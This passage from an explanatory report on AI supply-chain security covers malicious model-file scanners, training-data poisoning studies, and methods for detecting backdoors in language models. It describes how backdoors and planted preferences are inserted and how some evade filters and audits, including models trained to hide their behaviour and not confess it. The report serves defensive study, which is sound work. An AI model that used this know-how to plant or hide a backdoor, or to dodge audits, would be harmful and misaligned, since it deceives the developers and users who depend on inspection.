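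Results also vary between studies. Most of the malicious files in the benchmark come from a collection of 84 that Ali and Case also tested. In their test, Fickling detected only two of the 84 because it could not read many of the files. Different versions or settings may explain the gap between the studies. A published detection rate is a poor guide to how a scanner will perform in a team's own pipeline, so the team should test it on the kinds of files it uses.

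Tests of the scanners built into Hugging Face found similar problems in other formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan labelled every attack file "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle. Another scanner labelled two of the files "not a model". A user could easily take either label to mean the file was safe, when the scanner had failed to interpret it.

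False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. A scanner that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless uploads would raise about 1,050 false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. People who see this many false alarms may start to ignore real warnings.

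The false alarms arise because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Many image-recognition models, for example, use a general Python function called getattr to rebuild their parts, and attackers can use it too. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces how a file would use each suspicious function, without executing it, and uses a language model to judge the result. It missed none of the 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model, though, and with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple attack demonstrations that did no real damage.

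### Running the component in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated machine, with no passwords or valuable data on it, where a team can run a component and watch what it does. Just installing a package there is a useful test, because 94.4% of the malicious packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* attacked during installation.

A test of a model needs to continue after the model loads, because 19 of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face showed their harmful behaviour only when they ran. ModelShield, Ali and Case's system, loads a model, gives it an artificial input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. The test takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is quick enough for routine use.

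ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones in the older collection. Most of these misses are not very worrying, because in 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, often just printing a message. Five other files needed software missing from the test machine, and four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. These misses are more troubling because an attacker could deliberately write code that stays inactive in a sandbox but runs on the developer's machines.

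Scanning and sandboxing therefore work better together. In the sample of 10,000 models, ModelShield found five of the eight malicious files that the scanners had flagged. It missed two that crashed before their code ran and one that read a sensitive file but did nothing more. A sandbox also can't reveal a backdoor unless the test happens to include the trigger.

A model is not trustworthy merely because it has been public for a while. One model that gave an outsider control of the user's machine stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield flagged it. Hugging Face's own scanners had missed it. Waiting for others to find problems probably works less well for obscure models than for popular packages, because fewer people examine them.

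### Approval and the joint government guidance

Approval means recording that one exact file, identified by its hash, has passed the other steps and may enter the mirror. Each new version has to go through the same steps. Approval should also be reversible. If a later advisory covers the component, the team removes it from the mirror and uses the bill of materials to find everywhere it was used.

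Governments recommend much of this process. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in October 2025 and issued an updated edition in March 2026 jointly with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and leaves each organisation to decide which measures to put first.

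Both editions recommend model formats that cannot execute code and say these formats rarely have significant downsides. Both also warn that a matching hash can't reveal changes made before publication.

The 2026 edition is more specific about vetting. It tells organisations to require and maintain bills of materials for AI and software, to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to keep a registry of model versions that they have verified, tested and approved. It does not mention a waiting period for new releases, but it advises keeping software up to date with security patches.

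The first edition said that scanners for malware hidden in a model's weights had "proven effective against certain types" of hiding method. The joint edition also drops that claim and advises users to assess how well a tool works before relying on it. This is sensible advice, because the same scanners performed so differently in the two 2026 studies.

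## How training data gets corrupted and how its sources are checked

Scanners and sandboxes that catch malicious code can't detect a poisoned web page, because the page contains no such code. Developers therefore need separate checks on where their data comes from and whether anyone has changed it. These checks can rule out some kinds of tampering, but they can't show that a document's author wrote it in good faith.

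### Accidents, damage and backdoors

Training data often contains accidental faults. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mentions near-duplicate records, missing descriptions of the data, and a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. Deliberate poisoning is harder to remove by filtering, because an attacker can reword a document until it passes the filter.

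Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. The damage roughly follows Δ = Cε^a, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants estimated from experiments. Causing more damage therefore requires poisoning a larger share of the training tokens, and a developer can see serious damage in ordinary tests.

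A backdoor is much harder to notice. The NSA's guidance suggests that a slow decline in a system's performance probably comes from changes in its inputs, while an abrupt one is more likely to mean an attack. This may help detect crude sabotage, but a well-made backdoor doesn't reduce performance in normal use.

An attacker can also plant a false belief or a bias, such as a preference for one carmaker over another. Neither needs a trigger, so a tester can find it by asking the model about the right subject.

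### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning doesn't get harder as datasets grow, at least for one simple backdoor. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker would need more poisoned samples for a larger dataset.

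The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

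The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers counted the attack as a success if it raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents.

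The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing by the size of the dataset gives the poisoned share.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, smallest dataset | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights, standard dataset | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data. If 250 poisoned documents were also enough for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. However, the experiment did not test models with more than 13 billion weights.

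Souly and colleagues got similar results in two smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

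The study's researchers did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents than gibberish, which is easy to teach and of limited use to an attacker. They also did not test defences or fine-tune the models they had poisoned in pretraining into assistants. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so it was reasonable to hope that fine-tuning might remove a backdoor altogether.

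### Harder behaviours and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned data could teach a model a more harmful behaviour, and whether that behaviour would survive further training on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

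The backdoor survived all the later training. In the most successful version, the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computer. With 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts, the middle-sized model for 51.9%, and the smallest for 13.1%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary ability tests.

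This took far more than 250 poisoned documents. A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000, though they were much shorter than those in the earlier study. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters. With that trigger, the attack's success fell from 20% of prompts at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the researchers tested each smaller amount only once and an intermediate amount gave 0.8%, lower than the result with 2,500 documents.

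The comparison with Souly and colleagues is still informative. The 2,500 documents barely planted the harmful command, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught a model to produce gibberish.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in an agent with 4 billion weights. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success in that study depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite for a different attack, in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence that a small number of poisoned examples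 can be enough, but developers can't use it as a safety threshold.

It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents was more effective in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted preferences between companies and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different things, and their models were tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for the largest models.

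### Pages that anyone can write on

An attacker can put text on the open web by publishing a site or commenting on someone else's site. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl to estimate how often a comment would reach a training set. They replaced comments in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on real sites.

About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When a program extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Filters like those used for Olmo 3 then kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed.

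At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments were also readable questions and answers, which filters are more likely to keep than gibberish. The estimate shows that comments can get into the data, but not how many a working backdoor would need.

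Advertisements turned out to be a dead end for the attacker. Their content does not appear in the page text that crawlers save.

### Expired websites and captured edits

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and choose what later users download from it.

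Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the share would be at least 0.05%, and at least 0.1% for another dataset, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, and some of the sites had expired in the meantime.

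The researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They returned only error messages but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The resulting model misclassified their chosen image in 60% of trials.

Editable sites such as Wikipedia have a different weakness. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles on a known schedule, and developers train on those copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across other languages. In practice, bans and limits on editing would probably keep the actual shares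 well below those estimates.

The researchers notified the datasets' maintainers, who added a hash for each image to six datasets. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check these hashes. But three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back so that it could include trusted moderators' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The NSA's guidance still recommended random ordering and a review period in 2025.

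### Bought data, ratings and text from other models

A developer who buys a dataset depends on how the seller collected it. Poisoned datasets can cause wrong answers, and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study, that they can also lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Contractors who write or rate answers influence a model even more directly, because developers use their work to teach it how to behave. A dishonest rater could prefer the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears. An outsider could do the same with a stolen account, and the Mercor breach shows that criminals can get into a data contractor's systems. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers know less about how practical this kind of attack is than about poisoning the public web.

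Text written by other models can pass on whatever those models have learned. Having a model rewrite existing text can also remove some poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, gibberish and repeated instructions disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Rewriting web pages, as the Allen Institute did for mathematics, may therefore protect against crude attacks while leaving plausible falsehoods in place. The developer also has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

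### What source checks prove

Source checks don't examine the content itself, which is the job of filters.

| Check | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only from chosen sources | The data came from a source the developer trusts | The source made a mistake or copied someone else's poison |
| Record a hash at collection | Nobody has changed the data since then | Someone poisoned it earlier |
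| Require several sites to agree | The same material appears on more than one site | One attacker controls the sites, or they copied one another |
| Limit each supplier's share | No single supplier exceeds the limit | A small amount is enough, or one person uses several accounts |
| Vet contributors | The contributors are who they say they are | A real contributor is dishonest, or someone has stolen an account |

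A matching hash shows that a downloaded file is the one Wikipedia published, but not that its contents are accurate. Suppose someone adds a false sentence to an article at 9:00, Wikipedia copies the article at 9:10, and a volunteer deletes the sentence at 9:20. If Wikipedia publishes a hash of its copy, every later download will match the hash and still contain the false sentence.

An image can fail a hash check without having been poisoned. Carlini and colleagues compared images from Conceptual Captions, a dataset released in 2018, with what the same links returned in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. Rejecting every mismatch would have discarded 62% of the images still online, most of them presumably harmless.

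Hashes help least with general web crawls because, according to the NSA's guidance, there is no trusted original of a crawled page to compare with the copy. A developer can hash the crawl on arrival, but this detects only later tampering in storage.

For crawled data, the guidance recommends checking for agreement across sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attacker do more work, but it also discards accurate material that appears only once. The guidance advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. Many of them could follow that advice, but a developer of large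 language models would lose most of its training data.

The guidance also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier can honestly certify a poisoned dataset if nobody has found the poison. The certificate is more useful if it also describes how the supplier checked the data, and the guidance says suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works.

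Adding clean data is a poor defence against backdoors, though it should still reduce general damage, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. The guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model forgets them, but five months later Souly and colleagues showed that a backdoor could survive a more than twentyfold increase in clean data.

A percentage limit has the same problem. A supplier restricted to 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset could still provide 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The limit also has to apply to whoever wrote the text, because a supplier can distribute pages written entirely by other people, as Common Crawl did for most of Olmo 3's data.

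Limits work better in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and developers can know who wrote each example. Suppose a developer accepts at most 200 examples from any one contractor. The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750, so four contractors would have to cooperate, or one would have to obtain four accounts. The limit only works if the developer checks identities well enough to prevent duplicate accounts.

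Vetting people follows the same principle as the "Know Your Supplier" checks that Sherman recommends for organisations. Vetting can't establish that someone will be honest, so developers also need a record of who contributed what. The NSA's guidance recommends that whoever revises a dataset digitally sign the change. If a contractor later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find and remove all of that person's work, but may still have to retrain any model already trained on it.

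### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that people try to corrupt AI training data, but much less evidence that they have changed how a finished model behaves. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison them. They found one domain that matched the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Some attempts to corrupt training data are public. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. The campaign has not shown that it has damaged a model.

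The best evidence of material reaching training data concerns state propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes huge amounts of propaganda. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly crawl.

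DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because most are newer than the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Instead, it gave the model the opening sentence of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The result doesn't show that RT published the article to influence AI models, or that a finished chatbot would repeat the claims as true.

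Common Crawl had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce them. It archived many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without their articles because the articles loaded with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run.

Tests of chatbots are harder to interpret because many chatbots search the web before answering. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found a rate of only 5% in 416 answers from four chatbots. Links to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered, so the researchers blame gaps in reliable information more than successful manipulation. The study used only 13 different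 prompts, and because the chatbots were connected to search engines, it provides little evidence about what was in their training data.

Some other cases have been exaggerated because people confuse search with training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a reporter who invented a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on it, so they probably found it through live search. In a similar example from AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated a false report of Donald Trump's death.

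A company can immediately block a bad website from its chatbot's search results, but blocking the site doesn't change what the model has already learned from it.

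## Whether inspection can find hidden poison in data or models

Data from a known source can still be poisoned, so a developer may also want to look for poison directly, first in the data and later in the trained model. Both searches work fairly well when the developer knows roughly what the poison looks like, but they find much less otherwise. Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors.

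### Reading a random sample

Suppose a dataset contains 300 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a team reads some of the documents at random. The case is invented, but 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If a dataset has N documents, K of them poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one poisoned document is

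P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

For a sample of 100,000 documents, n/N is 1/3,000 and P is about 8%. To raise P to 95%, the team would have to read about 3.6 million documents. At one minute per document, reading them would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the team has to read about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. For Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents, that would be about 46 million. Sampling works much better when poison makes up a larger share of the data. If one document in every 1,000 were poisoned, a sample of 3,000 would give the same 95% chance.

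The team also has to recognise the poisoned documents, and even the sample of 3.6 million would contain only about three on average. A reader might notice a page that turns into gibberish after an odd phrase, but the web is full of broken text, and the reader would have to notice the same phrase again perhaps a million documents later. A readable comment that praises one company over another would look like any other comment.

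### Filters that read every document

Software can read the whole dataset, so the only difficulty is recognizing the poison. Data filters also have an advantage over the scanners that check model files, because nobody has to investigate their false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the 300 million documents, the developer could discard those 3 million with little loss. If it also caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, too few to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant more.

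Filters can catch crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* tested two on an older attack that put the same odd word in every poisoned example. One filter looked for unusual word counts, the other used a language model to pick out suspicious examples, and both found all of the poison.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters on poison that looks like ordinary work. They imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from its users. A dishonest user contributes examples that make the model more likely to repeat other people's questions. In a model with 14 billion weights, 50 such examples raised the share of questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

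The researchers then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried ten ways of filtering out the poisoned ones. They applied each of three anomaly detectors to the questions, the answers and the two together, and they asked a language model to judge each complete example. Five of the ten methods caught no poison. The best, an anomaly detector applied only to the answers, caught 39% of it, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language model caught 4%. The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag only 2% of the data, so a company willing to discard more would presumably have caught more.

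### Poison that nobody can see in the text

Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned examples demonstrated the behaviour they taught. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences even when the output has no visible connection with them. In one case, training on strings of numbers gave a model a preference for owls. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it is an unpromising method of attack.

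*Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov, Dur and colleagues published in February 2026, describes a version that works across model families. The poisoned data consists of short, bland answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. Training on it makes a model favour one of four arbitrary targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each trained model 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data of the same kind almost never named it.

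The researchers tested 11 defences, several of which had far more information than a real defender would:

- The word-count filter and the language model judge each had an ordinary version and an informed one. The informed word-count filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The informed judge knew the target and the method of attack, and had examples to learn from.
- Another model reworded every answer.
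- Four statistical methods looked for unusual groups of examples.
- A classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets.
- The last "defence" deleted 10% of the examples at random, as a baseline for the others.

The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The ordinary judge flagged at most 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining examples.

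| Target | After random deletion | After the informed judge | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The researchers call the reductions marginal, but rewording cut the Stalin result by three-quarters and, for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, cut the Reagan result from 78% to 24%. No defence stopped all four attacks. The classifier completely stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three between 34% and 56%.

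The attack's success also varies unpredictably across models and datasets. With the Reagan data, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74% and Gemma 4 12B 6%. With the Catholicism data, the rate was 12% for Qwen3 and 38% for Gemma. Clean versions of all three models scored zero.

Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, which is the study's main limitation. Because this attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, a few hundred such examples in a huge web crawl would probably do nothing. Developers are most at risk if they take a whole fine-tuning dataset from a single supplier or have a single model write it. Mixing in data from other suppliers should weaken the effect. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the examples, but they did not formally test whether other people would.

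### Questioning the finished model

A developer who can't find poison in the data can test what the model learned from it, but ordinary tests of ability do little to reveal backdoors. The small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, normally answered about 88% of simple questions correctly, but it accepted almost any wrong answer the user suggested if the request began with "Quartz ledger".

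A behavioural audit looks for hidden behaviour more actively, by questioning the model in many different ways. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor does this. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

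The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write varied texts, which the target continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools for inspecting the target's internal workings helped less.

How a model had learned its behaviour made a larger difference. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time against models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool barely helped against models that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An attacker can choose the training method, so the lower success rates are the better guide to a deliberate attack.

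Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the results don't measure false alarms. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) suggests these can be a serious problem. The study's backdoored model wrote insecure code when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. An automated auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on this model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one.

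The auditor's description of the trigger was much more useful than its verdict. The auditor correctly named the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model, and never mentioned it for the clean one. A developer could check this suspicion by giving the model the same tasks with and without other agents present. However, the study tested only one backdoored model and one clean one, and the backdoor was unusually clear-cut.

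Direct questions are also an unreliable way to find a backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* describes questioning a model with a constant preference for Reagan. A second model judged that "something is off" every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on a model that favoured Catholicism only when a request mentioned Reagan. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which direct questioning never revealed a model's hidden objective under realistic conditions, although methods that read the model's internals could.

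It is also somewhat unclear what should count as a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model will answer in Spanish if a request begins "Respond Spanish:". That phrase works much like a trigger, but nobody objects to it. The post concludes that a search for arbitrary backdoors will raise many false alarms, and that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is too strong, because some scanners have found backdoors without that knowledge.

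### Scanning a model for backdoors

The largest test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and independent testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

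Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the scanner has other clean and backdoored models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but has arguably been more successful, especially on larger models.

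The programme measured scanners by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner has an ROC-AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best scanners from four teams all reached 1.

Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same four scanners on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Such backdoors may still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. In a similar comparison on models that answer questions about a text, however, the median score fell by less than 0.05.

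Scanners often overfit to the models they were trained on, and changes in how a model was trained could make them less accurate. Combining scanners from different teams helped. False alarms remained a problem, partly because clean models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that has seen cows only in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it, so some of these alarms identify real vulnerabilities.

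A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's repair methods reduced the danger but could not guarantee a clean model.

The report also says that language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete". That looks too gloomy for simple backdoors, given a scanner that Microsoft announced less than two weeks later. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, it does not need to know the trigger or what the trigger does. It works in three steps:

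1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat text it memorised during training. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that backdoored models often reveal whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger.
2. It picks out phrases from this text that could be triggers.
3. It puts each phrase into ordinary prompts and watches the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

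The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same response, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion weights. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13.

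A pass from this scanner is useful evidence that a model has no backdoor. If one in 100 models from some source has a backdoor like those in the test, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 of them, as it did there, only about one in 800 of the models that pass will have one. The calculation doesn't cover other kinds of backdoor. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, because the output differs each time. Microsoft also says that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor entirely and can't check a model without access to its weights.

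### Reading a model's activations

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model. They propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation and instead uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input.

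The developer trains a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The developer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ, to find the ones most worth examining.

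In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour produced very large differences, and related prompts produced smaller differences that still stood out. The researchers scored the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts for eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, while a random order scored about 0.02.

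These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the backdoor. But the researchers included some prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a meaningless string of characters. A person also has to interpret the ranking, and even a clean model will have some prompts at the top.

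A linear probe is simpler but usually requires examples of the behaviour. The developer records the model's activations on inputs with and without the trigger, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, d, in the space of activations. For a new input with activations h, the score d · h shows which group the input resembles more.

Reese and colleagues describe a test of such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993. The average was nearly perfect, at 0.998, when the attacker had trained the model to give its malicious response immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could come later. The testers knew the triggers, but a real defender would not.

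*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites backdoor probes that scored above 0.99 without examples of the trigger. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, it is an open question whether these probes would also work on models trained to evade them. The probes detect a backdoor only as it activates, so they can monitor a model in use but are little help in inspecting one beforehand, unless the inspector happens to enter the trigger.

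A detector that runs during use has to examine every request, so even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which studied models that sort text into categories, the best detector in one set of tests scored at least 0.98 against four kinds of backdoor and flagged 3.3% to 3.7% of clean inputs. A detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts to clean models. At a rate of 5%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would have 50,000 false alarms.

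Researchers can also break activations down into more specific features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the response, so disabling it may leave the backdoor working.

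### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

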